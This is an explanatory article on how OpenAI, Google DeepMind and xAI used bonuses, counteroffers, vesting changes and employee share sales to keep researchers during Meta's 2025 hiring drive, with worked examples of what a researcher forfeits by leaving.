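# How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI Tried to Keep Their Researchers in the 2025 AI Talent War

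## Meta's 2025 recruiting drive and how AI researchers are paid

In June and July 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, hired researchers away from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other AI developers, and offered some of them unprecedented sums. Rival labs, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (the Google lab that builds Gemini) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), responded with bonuses, better individual terms and new stock.

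Meta was trying to catch up. Its newest models, Llama 4, had disappointed developers, and critics accused it of publishing test scores that made the models look better than they were. Meta had also repeatedly delayed the largest Llama 4 model, Fortune (2025) reported, and had tried and failed to buy two start-ups, Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity, so it turned to recruiting individuals. It invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, in a deal that brought Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to Meta. On 30 June Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff in a memo that Wang and the investor Nat Friedman would lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and named eleven recruits, most of them from OpenAI. By August, when Meta froze hiring in its AI division, it had recruited more than fifty researchers and engineers, according to a *Wall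 Street Journal* report cited by CFO Dive.

In a July interview with *The Information*, quoted in Siegler's *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*, Zuckerberg argued that a company about to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing should do whatever it takes to get the 50 or 70 best researchers to use it. Their pay would be small next to Meta's capital spending, which the company forecast at $66 billion to $72 billion for 2025 alone. Even if Meta paid seventy people $300 million each over four years, almost certainly far more than it did, the total would be $21 billion, or $5.25 billion a year. Google could afford similar sums, but OpenAI and xAI relied largely on investors' money and had more reason to pay in stock.

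### How large the offers were

The best-known figure for Meta's offers came from Sam Altman, chief executive of its competitor OpenAI. He said on his brother's podcast in mid-June that Meta had offered many of his staff $100 million signing bonuses and even higher yearly pay, but that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025) reported his remarks on 17 June. On 26 June Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers leaving OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, said it was "fake news" that he was getting such a sum, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (2025).

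Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, responded to Altman at an internal meeting, and his remarks leaked to *The Verge*. According to The Decoder (2025), he called Altman's account dishonest and exaggerated, saying that Meta made large offers only to a few senior people and that these were more complicated than a cash bonus. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that he told employees Meta was filling "a small number of leadership roles" and that the $100 million was total compensation.

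At the start of July, *Wired* reported even larger offers, citing several people with direct knowledge of the deals. They said Meta had made at least ten offers to OpenAI staff of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million of it in the first year. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the statements false and said the company's packages had been "misrepresented all over the place".

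These accounts differ less than their tone suggests. Bosworth disputed the form of the offers and how many people got them, but he did not dispute that a few were offered $100 million. Zuckerberg told *The Information* that many of the specific numbers were inaccurate, then described "a very hot market" in which every lab wanted the same few people. The form of an offer matters because a researcher with a signing bonus gets the cash soon after joining, whereas one with $100 million a year in stock may have to stay to collect it and bears the risk that the share price falls. Reports of the stock terms conflict, though both could be true of different people. *Wired*'s sources described stock that vested immediately, while Bloomberg reported grants that depended on performance and could take longer than the usual four years to pay out.

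Bloomberg reported that Meta's package for Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's work on large AI models, was worth $200 million over several years. Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, as much as $1.5 billion (Shibu, 2025). That total assumed top bonuses and an excellent run for Meta's shares, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta some months later for undisclosed pay.

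Most of the people Meta approached were probably discussing much less. A venture capitalist who had spoken to several of them said that Zuckerberg's calls started at $2 million a year, according to *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff* (Nolan, 2025). Even that is several times the base pay of Meta's research engineers, which was at most $440,000 according to *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025). The rest of a large package is mostly stock, which comes with conditions.

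### What a researcher gives up by leaving

Ruth, a hypothetical researcher, joins an AI lab on a salary of $400,000. She earns it month by month and keeps it whatever happens next. The lab also pays her with an equity grant, which is company stock or a right to it, worth $4 million on the day she starts.

She does not own it yet. Vesting is the schedule on which granted equity becomes the employee's own, and Ruth's takes four years. Such schedules commonly open with a vesting cliff, a first period of employment during which no equity vests. With a one-year cliff, the arrangement that Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, describes, the first 25 per cent arrives in one piece after twelve months. From then on, suppose Ruth receives one forty-eighth of the grant, about $83,000, each month. If the share price stays where it was, her position looks like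 this:

| Ruth leaves after | Stock she keeps | Stock she forfeits |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | nothing | $4 million |
| 12 months | $1 million | $3 million |
| 18 months | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 36 months | $3 million | $1 million |

A rival that wants to hire her after 18 months must therefore pay $2.5 million just to make up for what she would lose by leaving. This payment is called a buy-out. Meta's 2025 offers compensated recruits for the equity they forfeited, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

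The share price seldom stays where it was. Ruth's grant fixed a number of shares on her first day, so the buy-out moves with their value. Once she has passed the cliff, it is

buy-out = G × (1 − m/48) × (P₁/P₀),

where G is the value of the grant when the lab made it, m the number of months she has worked, P₀ the share price at the start and P₁ the price now. If the price has doubled, the rival has to find $5 million. If it has halved, $1.25 million will do, and Ruth is much easier to hire.

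The rival's vesting schedule matters too. If it gives her $2.5 million in its own stock, vesting evenly over four years, she gets $52,000 a month, compared with $83,000 from her old grant. Matching that monthly income would take a $4 million grant, as large as the original. A new cliff would add another risk, since she would get none of the stock if she fell out with her new employer and left in the first year. Stock that vests on the first day, as described in *Wired*'s report, avoids both problems, so immediate vesting may be worth more to a recruit than it appears.

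The buy-out of unvested stock is small compared with the biggest offers. Ruth's $2.5 million is 2.5 per cent of $100 million. Senior people had more at stake, and Nolan cites rumours that OpenAI's top researchers earned over $10 million a year, but even a grant ten times the size of Ruth's would leave only $25 million to replace. Unvested stock can keep someone from leaving for a somewhat better package, but not for $300 million.

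Ruth's employer can make it more expensive for a rival to hire her. It can promise a retention bonus, which is money or stock for staying, usually paid in instalments or after a set period. If the lab promises her $800,000 in eight quarterly payments, a rival trying to hire her the next day needs $3.3 million to replace what she would lose by leaving, though the bonus adds less to that sum with each payment she collects. The lab can also give her more unvested stock through an off-cycle grant, an equity grant made outside the normal yearly pay review. A counteroffer is an offer of better terms to an employee who has, or is about to get, an offer from another employer. A lab that relies on counteroffers spends money only on employees it knows a rival is trying to hire, but its staff may learn that they can get a raise by talking to a competitor.

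AI labs were making large retention offers before Meta's 2025 recruiting drive. Fortune (2024) reported that by the start of 2024, Google was giving some AI staff seven-figure stock grants to keep them from leaving for OpenAI. OpenAI offered retention bonuses above $2 million and equity above $20 million to people who might have left for Safe Superintelligence, according to a Reuters report that Nolan cites.

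Employers record the stock they give staff as an expense, called stock-based compensation, even when no cash changes hands. In simple terms, Ruth's grant adds about $1 million a year to the lab's expenses for four years, whether she eventually gets $10 million for the shares or nothing. Before Meta began its recruiting drive, OpenAI's stock-based compensation had already grown more than fivefold, to $4.4 billion in 2024, *The Information* reported. That was well above its revenue for the year.

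### Public and private stock

What Ruth can do with her vested $1.5 million depends on where she works. Google's shares trade on a public exchange, so if she works at Google DeepMind, she can sell them once they vest and pay off a mortgage. A rival can also use the share price to calculate exactly what she would forfeit by leaving.

OpenAI and xAI were private companies in 2025, so their shares had no open market. Employees could turn their stock into cash only when the company arranged a sale, typically a tender offer, in which employees may sell shares at a set price to investors or to the company. The company has a large say in when this happens and who may take part. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI limited the sale it was preparing in August 2025 to current and former employees with at least two years' service. If Ruth had left OpenAI after 18 months, she would have owned $1.5 million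 of stock that she could not sell in that sale. A careful recruit would ask the new employer to cover some of that stock too, which would push the buy-out from $2.5 million towards the full $4 million.

The advantage of private stock was its growth in value. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in December 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and at about $500 billion in an October 2025 share sale, according to Allocations, a company that sells investment services. That rise would lift the value of Ruth's unvested stock from $2.5 million to roughly $8 million, ignoring any new shares the company issued in between. No bonus in the example comes close to that. But the gain is only on paper, and Ruth has to trust that she will find a buyer.

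Tax complicates the comparison further, because two colleagues with equal grants on paper can keep quite different amounts. OpenAI has used profit participation units. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026) describes these as typically producing capital gains on sale. OpenAI's newer grants are restricted stock units, which are promises of shares once conditions are met. Employees may owe ordinary income tax on these when there is a sale or a stock-market listing.

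Google DeepMind could use noncompete clauses, which don't depend on stock, to bar departing employees from joining a rival for a set time. Nolan writes that DeepMind was reportedly holding some researchers to noncompetes of six to twelve months while paying their full salaries. These researchers lose little money in the short run, but a rival has to wait up to a year for them to start.

### What the evidence can establish

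Hardly any of the figures above come from a contract or payslip, and the kinds of evidence behind them are unreliable for different reasons.

Leaked memos are good evidence of what managers told their staff. Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June, which Fortune printed in full, shows who had joined and who would lead, but contains nothing on pay. In a message obtained by *Wired* and relayed by Quartz, OpenAI's research chief told employees that the company was "recalibrating comp". This shows what OpenAI intended, but not what anyone later received.

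Unnamed sources were accurate about hiring. On 28 June, Fortune (2025) carried a report, based on such sources, that four OpenAI researchers had signed with Meta, and two days later Zuckerberg's memo listed all four. The sources' pay figures have not been confirmed in this way. A source may have seen one offer letter, or may be adding up salary, bonus and stock on optimistic assumptions, as with the $1.5 billion figure for Tulloch.

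The executives spoke on the record, but each had a reason to distort the figure. Altman could say his staff had turned down a fortune, and The Decoder suggested he might also be trying to make recruiting more expensive for Meta. Bosworth was talking to Meta employees who had received no such offers. The Zurich researcher knew the most, since he was describing his own contract, but he ruled out only one number.

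Meta's financial statements are the most reliable source but the least detailed. On its *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), the company told investors that employee pay would be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure, partly because of the AI staff it was hiring. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2025) repeated the forecast, citing "particularly AI talent". AdExchanger reported that by mid-2026 Meta's finance chief was still naming those hires among the causes of rising expenses. The drive therefore cost enough to noticeably affect the accounts of a company with $47.5 billion in quarterly revenue. The average pay per recruit cannot be calculated from these figures, because they also include thousands of other employees. OpenAI and xAI are private and published no such quarterly accounts in 2025, so even their totals come from leaks.

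## Counteroffers to individuals and OpenAI's August 2025 award

By April 2024, before Meta's hiring drive, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had personally called an employee who was thinking of joining OpenAI and offered a pay rise, according to HR Grapevine (2024). Meta was also making counteroffers to its own AI staff, a change from its earlier practice.

### What the labs offered before June 2025

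The fullest account of the sums is a May 2025 Reuters report, republished by Gulf Times, for which Reuters spoke to a dozen people involved in recruiting AI researchers. Two of them, whom Reuters did not name, said OpenAI had offered $2 million bonuses and at least $20 million in equity to a few top researchers who had shown interest in Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They said others, who had offers from the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, received at least $1 million to stay. Reuters did not report that the larger sums were paid. OpenAI declined to comment.

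Some of the researchers drawn to Safe Superintelligence had to stay only one year to collect the whole $2 million bonus. The equity probably gave them more reason to stay, though Reuters did not give its vesting schedule. If $20 million in equity vested evenly over the usual four years, a researcher who left after one year would keep $7 million, including the bonus, and forfeit $15 million.

Google DeepMind offered top researchers packages of $20 million a year, according to Reuters's sources. Top engineers at large technology companies averaged $542,000 in salary and equity, according to the pay tracker Comprehensive.io. Reuters did not separate counteroffers from offers to new recruits, so some of the $20 million packages may have been offered to recruits. Google declined to comment.

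DeepMind's paid noncompetes, described in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025), were much cheaper. For someone on Ruth's $400,000 salary, six to twelve months would cost the lab $200,000 to $400,000, a small fraction of a $20 million package. The noncompete delays the rival's hire while the researcher's knowledge of DeepMind's unpublished work goes out of date. But the lab gets no work for its money, and the clause doesn't make staying more appealing. It may also put off potential recruits. OpenAI could not easily have copied the method, since California law voids nearly all employee noncompetes.

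### How the labs answered Meta

As news spread that four more OpenAI researchers were leaving for Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote to staff on Slack. In the message, sent on 28 June 2025, he compared the losses to a burglary (Ngo, 2025, *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'*). He said that he, Altman and other leaders were working "around the clock to talk to those with offers" (The Decoder, *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*). Besides "recalibrating comp", the company was looking for "creative ways to recognize and reward top talent" (Entrepreneur, *‘I’ll Fight to Keep Every One of You’*).

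Chen then wrote that he would fight to keep everyone, but added, "I won't do so at the price of fairness to others". This is hard to reconcile with individual counteroffers, because if two researchers do similar work and only one has an offer from Meta, matching it leaves the other paid less for having stayed loyal. The memo contained no amounts, and none of the individual terms that OpenAI discussed that week appear to have become public.

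Seven other OpenAI leaders added messages asking staff to tell their managers if Meta approached them. One warned about "exploding offers", which expire within days or hours. Such deadlines are a way to prevent counteroffers, since they leave the current employer no time to respond and the researcher no time to compare. OpenAI had paused most of its operations that week to give staff a rest, and one executive expected Meta to use the break to press people into deciding "fast and in isolation".

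Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, played down money in public. In July, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*) that Meta was not at the frontier of AI and that its spending was "probably rational" for a company that was behind. He argued that people who believed in the mission mostly wanted to work at the frontier to influence how the technology developed. He accepted that "one has to pay people their market rates", which kept going up. Sharma (2025), in *Why Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls Meta's AI poaching 'rational'*, reported the remarks as an argument that mission should count for more than money.

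Hassabis had an obvious interest in his staff believing this, and the going rate for DeepMind's top researchers was already $20 million a year, if Reuters's sources were right. But the researcher Noam Brown's experience offers some support. He considered several employers in 2023 and told Reuters that OpenAI was "actually financially not the best option that I had". He chose it because it would put people and computing power behind the work he wanted to do. This is only one person's reason for joining a lab, though, and a researcher who already has that backing may weigh a nine-figure offer differently.

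No published report appears to document a counteroffer by xAI to one of its own researchers. Musk claimed that xAI hired without "insane" initial pay, but that covers only what new hires started on and doesn't rule out large increases later. The Verge's sources said in August that xAI was making aggressive offers to OpenAI's top people. Both accounts could be true if xAI offered modest salaries and a lot of stock.

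The closest documented case is from Tesla, another of Musk's companies. Ethan Knight left Tesla for xAI in April 2024, and Musk said that Knight would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk announced he was raising the pay of Tesla's AI engineers. HR Grapevine reported that the increases depended on progress milestones, but it criticised the details as vague and could not tell whether engineers needed an outside offer to qualify. Unlike a retention bonus, milestone pay depends on finishing work rather than on staying, so an engineer who doubts that the project will hit its targets has less reason to turn down a recruiter.

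### Matching single offers or paying whole teams

A lab can match outside offers when researchers bring them in, or it can pay more to everyone a rival might approach. Matching looks cheaper. If a lab has 1,000 technical staff, 50 of them get serious outside offers in a year, and keeping each one costs $10 million, matching costs $500 million. Giving all 1,000 people $1 million costs $1 billion, most of which goes to people who were not about to leave.

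Matching stays cheaper as long as

q × c < b,

where q is the share of staff who bring in an offer, c the average cost of matching one, and b the amount per head that the lab would otherwise pay everyone. With these numbers the two policies cost the same when q reaches 10 per cent, or 100 people.

But q depends on the policy, and it rises as staff learn that an outside offer brings a raise. Pitchik and Siow (1997) modelled a version of this problem, in which employers can observe a worker's ability only if she promotes herself. When firms pay the going rate, the most able workers spend too much effort on self-promotion. In an AI lab, this might mean time spent on interviews, talks and social media instead of research.

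People who get no offers can suffer too. In *Raids and Imitation*, later published as "Raids and Offer Matching", Lazear (1983) argues that workers who fail to attract outside offers acquire a stigma that affects their wages. The strength of the stigma depends on the size of the market, the chance that firms discover a worker's ability, and how fast information spreads. In some occupations, workers whom rivals have tried to hire are soon treated very differently from those they have not. AI research in 2025 looks like such an occupation. Reuters's sources put the number of elite researchers at between a few dozen and about a thousand, and Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg was working from a "literal list" of targets. A researcher who heard nothing from Meta that June could infer that she was less sought after, and her manager could infer the same.

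There is also an argument for matching outside offers. *Counteroffers and Efficiency in Competitive Labor Markets with Asymmetric Information* models an employer who knows more about a worker's ability than outsiders do. Outsiders judge the worker by her job, so the employer may withhold a promotion that would reveal her ability. The model predicts that people end up in the right jobs if the employer can match outside offers. Perri (2006) found something similar for universities, where publications attract offers from rivals. Professors in his model also care about things other than pay, and a university that committed to never making counteroffers would reduce overall welfare. The likely reason is that some professors would then leave for higher pay even though their old job suited them better.

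Perri also found that a university may raise pay in advance so that its professors need not prove their worth to rivals. OpenAI did something similar in August. But in the example above, a $1 million bonus for everyone will not keep any of the 50 people whose offers cost $10 million each to match. The lab may have to match those offers as well, which would bring its total spending to $1.5 billion. OpenAI seems to have used both methods, talking privately with those who had offers and making a general payment to the technical staff around them.

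### The August 2025 award

On 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI launched its GPT-5 model, Altman announced a "special one-time award" in a Slack message. *The Information* broke the news of the payments, and *The Verge* obtained the message. *The Verge*'s article survives in a Digitpatrox repost, *OpenAI gives some employees a ‘special’ multimillion-dollar bonus*. Altman wrote that the company had been reviewing technical pay "given the movement in the market" and planned to keep raising pay as the company did better.

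The award went to researchers and software engineers in areas including applied engineering, scaling and safety. About 1,000 people qualified, roughly a third of the full-time staff. Sources told *The Verge* that the amounts depended on role and seniority. The most sought-after researchers would get mid-single-digit millions of dollars, and engineers would get hundreds of thousands on average. OpenAI would pay the award quarterly over two years, and each person could choose cash, OpenAI stock or a mix. OpenAI had never made such a payment to so many employees. Later reports, such as NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*, repeat these figures without independently confirming them.

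*OpenAI August 2025 Retention Bonus Structure*, a web page that collects anonymous comments from the workplace forum Blind, gives more detail but is a much weaker source. One commenter gave figures of $300,000 for a senior engineer, $700,000 for a staff engineer (the next grade) and, less certainly, $1.5 million for the grade above that. The commenter thought $1.5 million might be the minimum for researchers. Anyone employed on 29 July would qualify. Because that date fell before the announcement, nobody could have hurried to join or delayed resigning to qualify.

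These comments may explain why reports disagree about the largest payments. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites the *Wall Street Journal* for retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, well below *The Verge*'s figure. If engineers could get at most $1.5 million and top researchers at least that much, the two reports may describe different groups.

A false story claimed that OpenAI gave the same $1.5 million to every employee. It spread through blogs and low-quality news sites, according to a commenter on the forum thread *Open AI announces $1.5 million bonus for every employee*, whose title repeats the mistake. The commenter said that about 1,000 technical staff got up to that amount over two years. The total also makes the story less plausible, since giving $1.5 million to each of some 3,000 people would cost $4.5 billion, slightly more than OpenAI's entire stock-based compensation for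 2024. OpenAI's stock-based compensation in 2025 did average $1.5 million per employee (Fortune, 2026), which adds to the confusion, but that unrelated figure is an average of all equity pay for the year, not a bonus.

### What a recipient would lose by leaving

Suppose OpenAI awards a researcher $3 million, paid in quarterly instalments of $375,000. If she resigns after three payments, she has collected $1.125 million and gives up the remaining $1.875 million, assuming she must still be an employee to receive each instalment.

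That condition is plausible but poorly documented. *The Verge*'s article does not mention it. The best evidence is the anonymous commenter on Blind, who wrote that the award "vests quarterly", which would normally mean that a leaver loses whatever has not yet vested. Without such a rule, the award would be a thank-you present in eight parts, and a recipient could take it with her to Meta. Assuming the rule holds, and using the commenter's amounts for engineers, the sums look like this:

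| Award | Each quarter | Lost by leaving after three payments |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 (senior engineer) | $37,500 | $187,500 |
| $700,000 (staff engineer) | $87,500 | $437,500 |
| $1.5 million (senior staff engineer) | $187,500 | $937,500 |
| $3 million (researcher, hypothetical) | $375,000 | $1.875 million |

Choosing stock over cash could raise these amounts. According to the same commenter, OpenAI priced the stock at its earlier valuation of $300 billion, although it was already preparing a share sale at about $500 billion. If so, a $3 million award taken entirely in stock would be worth roughly $5 million at the new price, and a researcher who left after three payments would forfeit about $3.1 million. Someone who needed the money soon might still prefer cash.

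The award is tiny compared with Meta's largest offers. The $3 million comes to $1.5 million a year, while a reported $300 million over four years averages $75 million a year, fifty times as much. The gap is smaller for researchers who received Meta's lower offers. The offers in Zuckerberg's calls reportedly started at $2 million a year in total pay, whereas the award came on top of what OpenAI already paid. An extra $1.5 million a year could remove most or all of the financial reason for these researchers to move.

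### Cost and resentment

OpenAI has not published the cost of the award, but the reported amounts allow a rough estimate. If 200 of the 1,000 recipients were researchers averaging $3 million and the other 800 were engineers averaging $500,000, the total would be $1 billion over two years. The total would be about $570 million with 100 researchers at the same average and 900 engineers averaging $300,000, and about $1.7 billion with 300 researchers averaging $4 million and 700 engineers averaging $700,000. The page that collects the Blind comments puts the cost above $1.5 billion, an average of more than $1.5 million per person, which looks high if most recipients were engineers.

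On the middle estimate, OpenAI spent about as much on 1,000 people as Meta would have spent on three or four of its largest reported packages. Much of the money must have gone to people who would have stayed anyway. OpenAI could not know in advance who would stay, and asking employees to prove they would leave would have sent them to recruiters.

*The Verge* pointed out that roughly 2,000 employees got nothing, including some who had worked without a break on that week's launches, and warned that this might cause jealousy. It also reported that the mood was good just after the GPT-5 launch, but people may have felt differently once the payments began. Chen had promised in June not to keep researchers at the expense of fairness to others. The award was fairer to engineers whom Meta had never called than secret counteroffers were, but it created a new division between technical staff and everyone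 else.

Another problem arises when the payments end after two years. The yearly income of the researcher with the $3 million award will then fall by $1.5 million unless OpenAI replaces the award, and she will have no instalments left to lose by leaving.

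## Equity grants, vesting rules and employee share sales

OpenAI's August 2025 award ends after two years, whereas an equity grant usually takes four years to vest. If the company's value rises faster than the stock vests, a researcher's unvested shares can be worth more in her second year than on the day she joined, so she would lose more by leaving then.

Suppose OpenAI gave a researcher $1 million of stock in April 2025, at its $300 billion valuation, and the stock vests evenly over four years.

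| Date | OpenAI's valuation | Value of the whole grant | Unvested part |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $300 billion | $1 million | $1 million |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $1.67 million | $1.46 million |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | $2.84 million | $1.89 million |

After sixteen months, the researcher owns a third of her grant, but leaving would cost her almost twice as much as it would have at the start, even though OpenAI has not granted her any more shares.

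The table ignores dilution, the fall in each holder's percentage of a company when it issues new shares. This matters because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) gives its valuation before that money as $730 billion, and the $852 billion is the sum of the two. The new investors' cash raised the company's total value but not the value of each existing share, so the fairer comparison is with $730 billion. On that basis the grant was worth about $2.4 million in August 2026, before allowing for any other new shares.

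The incentive to stay also varies across the staff. An employee who joined in 2021 may have fully vested her first grant and can keep it if she leaves, while one who joined in August 2026 received stock at the $852 billion valuation and has no gain to lose yet. The incentive is strongest for people who joined shortly before a jump in value, and it weakens if the value drops. If the valuation fell back to $300 billion, the unvested part in the last row would be worth $667,000.

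### Faster vesting at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's researchers hold publicly traded Google shares, whose price depends on Google's whole business, but the lab could change the size and timing of its grants. It gave off-cycle grants specifically to AI researchers and cut vesting on some packages from four years to three, according to Reuters sources quoted by Gulf Times. DeepMind made both changes before Meta's summer recruiting drive.

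Take a $12 million grant, with a steady share price and no cliff:

| Time since grant | Unvested, four-year schedule | Unvested, three-year schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $9 million | $8 million |
| 2 years | $6 million | $4 million |
| 3 years | $3 million | nothing |

Vesting the same total over three years instead of four gives the researcher $4 million a year rather than $3 million, so a rival has to beat a higher yearly income. But the rival has less unvested equity to buy out at every date, and the researcher can leave without forfeiting any a year sooner.

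Off-cycle grants can restore the researcher's unvested stock. If DeepMind gives her another $6 million after two years, her unvested stock rises from $4 million to $10 million, and her manager doesn't have to wait for the yearly review when a recruiter calls her. Combining faster vesting with off-cycle grants costs more than it first appears to, because a lab that pays out stock faster has to grant new stock sooner to give her the same incentive to stay.

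### Why OpenAI dropped its cliff

OpenAI cut its vesting cliff for new hires from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was removing the cliff. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) attributes this to a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources. The *Journal* also reported that xAI had made a similar change in the summer, but it is unclear whether xAI shortened its cliff or abolished it.

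Removing a cliff makes an offer safer for a recruit. Ruth, the hypothetical researcher with a $4 million grant, would keep about $917,000 if her new employer dismissed her after eleven months, instead of nothing. Most of the improvement came in April, when the six-month cliff limited her possible loss to about five months' vesting, or $417,000. The December change eliminated that risk.

A cliff does give people who have already joined a reason to stay, though. Under the old rule, an employee with a $4 million grant would collect $1 million by staying from her eleventh month to her twelfth. With no cliff, she collects $83,000 for that month. A rival hiring her after eleven months would also have to replace only $3.1 million of unvested stock instead of the full $4 million. The new rule doesn't benefit anyone who has been at OpenAI for more than a year, which probably includes most of the people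 Meta was calling.

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, gave staff a different reason, saying the change was meant to let new employees take risks without fear of being let go before they received any stock (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). This is plausible, because a researcher whose first $1 million depends on staying employed for twelve months has good reason to choose a safe project in month nine. Nusca attributes the change to the talent war. Both explanations could be true, but neither explains the change as a way to keep existing staff.

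### OpenAI's share sales

OpenAI has let employees turn their private stock into cash through repeated tender offers, on terms that have become more generous.

In late 2024 SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock at $210 a share, which valued the company at $157 billion. According to a source cited in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* (Goldman, 2024), about 400 current and former employees held stock that OpenAI had issued more than two years earlier, and each could sell up to $10 million of it. Their eligible stock was worth $2 billion, an average of $5 million each. If too many people wanted to sell, current staff had priority, and OpenAI guaranteed former staff only $2 million each.

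Before June 2024, OpenAI's rules were much harsher on leavers and penalised those who joined a competitor. They gave employees a strong reason to stay, because they put even vested stock at risk. OpenAI dropped them after criticism. Goldman noted that even the Anthropic founders who had left OpenAI in 2021 seemed to qualify under the looser rules.

SoftBank bought another $1 billion of employee shares in 2025 at the $300 billion valuation, Clark (2025) reported in August in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*. OpenAI was by then preparing a much larger sale, for which it first planned $6 billion and then authorised $10.3 billion. Current and former employees had sold $6.6 billion of stock by early October at a $500 billion valuation. The buyers included Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX of Abu Dhabi and T. Rowe Price, according to Ghaffary (2025)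 in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*. OpenAI did not let its early investors sell.

OpenAI also raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million. According to press reports, more than 600 people sold shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum. If so, those 75 people received $2.25 billion, about a third of the total, and the others averaged roughly $8 million. These are among the largest sums that employees appear to have received, rather than just been offered, in the talent war.

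Accounts of the two-year rule differ. Clark wrote that sellers needed two years at the company, but a CNBC report, reproduced in Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation*, said they must have held their shares for more than two years. The difference matters for retention because a service requirement gives an employee in her twentieth month a reason to stay four more months, while a holding period continues whether or not she still works at OpenAI.

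In August 2026 current and former employees sold about another $7 billion of shares at the $852 billion valuation, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Calcalist. Investors had bought the shares in earlier sales, which cost OpenAI almost no cash. This time OpenAI was the buyer, and it spent more than half the value of its 2025 revenue, money it could have used for computing. The purchase let staff sell without waiting for a stock-market listing. OpenAI had confidentially filed for one in June, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026), but was said to be considering a delay.

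### xAI's sale and its merger with SpaceX

xAI's share sale was tiny by comparison. In June 2025 the company launched a $300 million offer for staff shares at a valuation of $113 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report carried by The Irish Times. That was less than 0.3 per cent of the company, whereas OpenAI's October sale covered 1.3 per cent.

The price of xAI's staff shares came from its March 2025 takeover of X, Musk's social network. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, but Musk controlled both companies, so no independent buyer had tested those figures. If new investors paid the same price for staff shares, it would be more believable to an employee deciding whether to stay.

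In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out the terms for employees. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Current and former staff, other than Musk, had until 27 February to choose $75.46 in cash for each vested share instead. The agreement valued a SpaceX share at $526.59 for tax purposes, which made the cash and the stock worth the same on paper.

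Suppose an xAI engineer held 20,000 restricted stock units, half of them vested. For the vested half, she could take either $754,600 before tax or 1,433 SpaceX shares. The unvested half became 1,433 SpaceX units on the same vesting schedule, so she would lose just as much by resigning right after the merger as right before it. In some other takeovers, all unvested stock vests at once, and employees can leave without losing it.

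Staff held about 82.5 million of these units in late January, worth $6.2 billion at the cash price, though some had already vested. The same price implies a value of about $241 billion for all xAI's issued shares, more than twice the June 2025 valuation, with part of the increase coming from new investors' money. But Musk's companies had again set the price between themselves.

Wilson reports that SpaceX split each share into five in May 2026 and listed in June at $135 a share. The engineer who chose stock would then have had 7,165 shares worth about $967,000, 28 per cent more than the cash, though she may have faced limits on selling them after the listing. Her unvested units rose in value by the same proportion, and the listing made them easier to value, both for her and for anyone trying to hire her.

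### Do share sales keep people?

Researchers do not have to stay at OpenAI to take part in these sales. The shares sold are vested, so employees who leave keep them, and OpenAI now lets former staff sell too. Companies and reporters still usually describe the sales as a retention tool. Ghaffary wrote that the October sale could help OpenAI persuade staff to turn down Meta's offers.

The incentive to stay comes from the stock a researcher has not yet earned. If she has $5 million unvested but thinks there is only an even chance of ever selling it at that price, it is worth about $2.5 million to her. If she then sees colleagues sell for cash and raises the chance to 80 per cent, it is worth $4 million, and a rival's offer has to be $1.5 million better. By June 2026, OpenAI had completed at least eight such sales in five years, which brought employees more than $9 billion, according to *The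 Information*, as cited by Wilson.

Share sales also remove a source of resentment, since employees may owe tax on stock before they can sell any of it. Javier Avalos, who runs Caplight, a firm that tracks private share prices, told *The Information* that OpenAI's staff would have been "fully vested and holding on for a while", which puts pressure on the company to let them sell. Without a sale, they might leave for an employer with listed shares.

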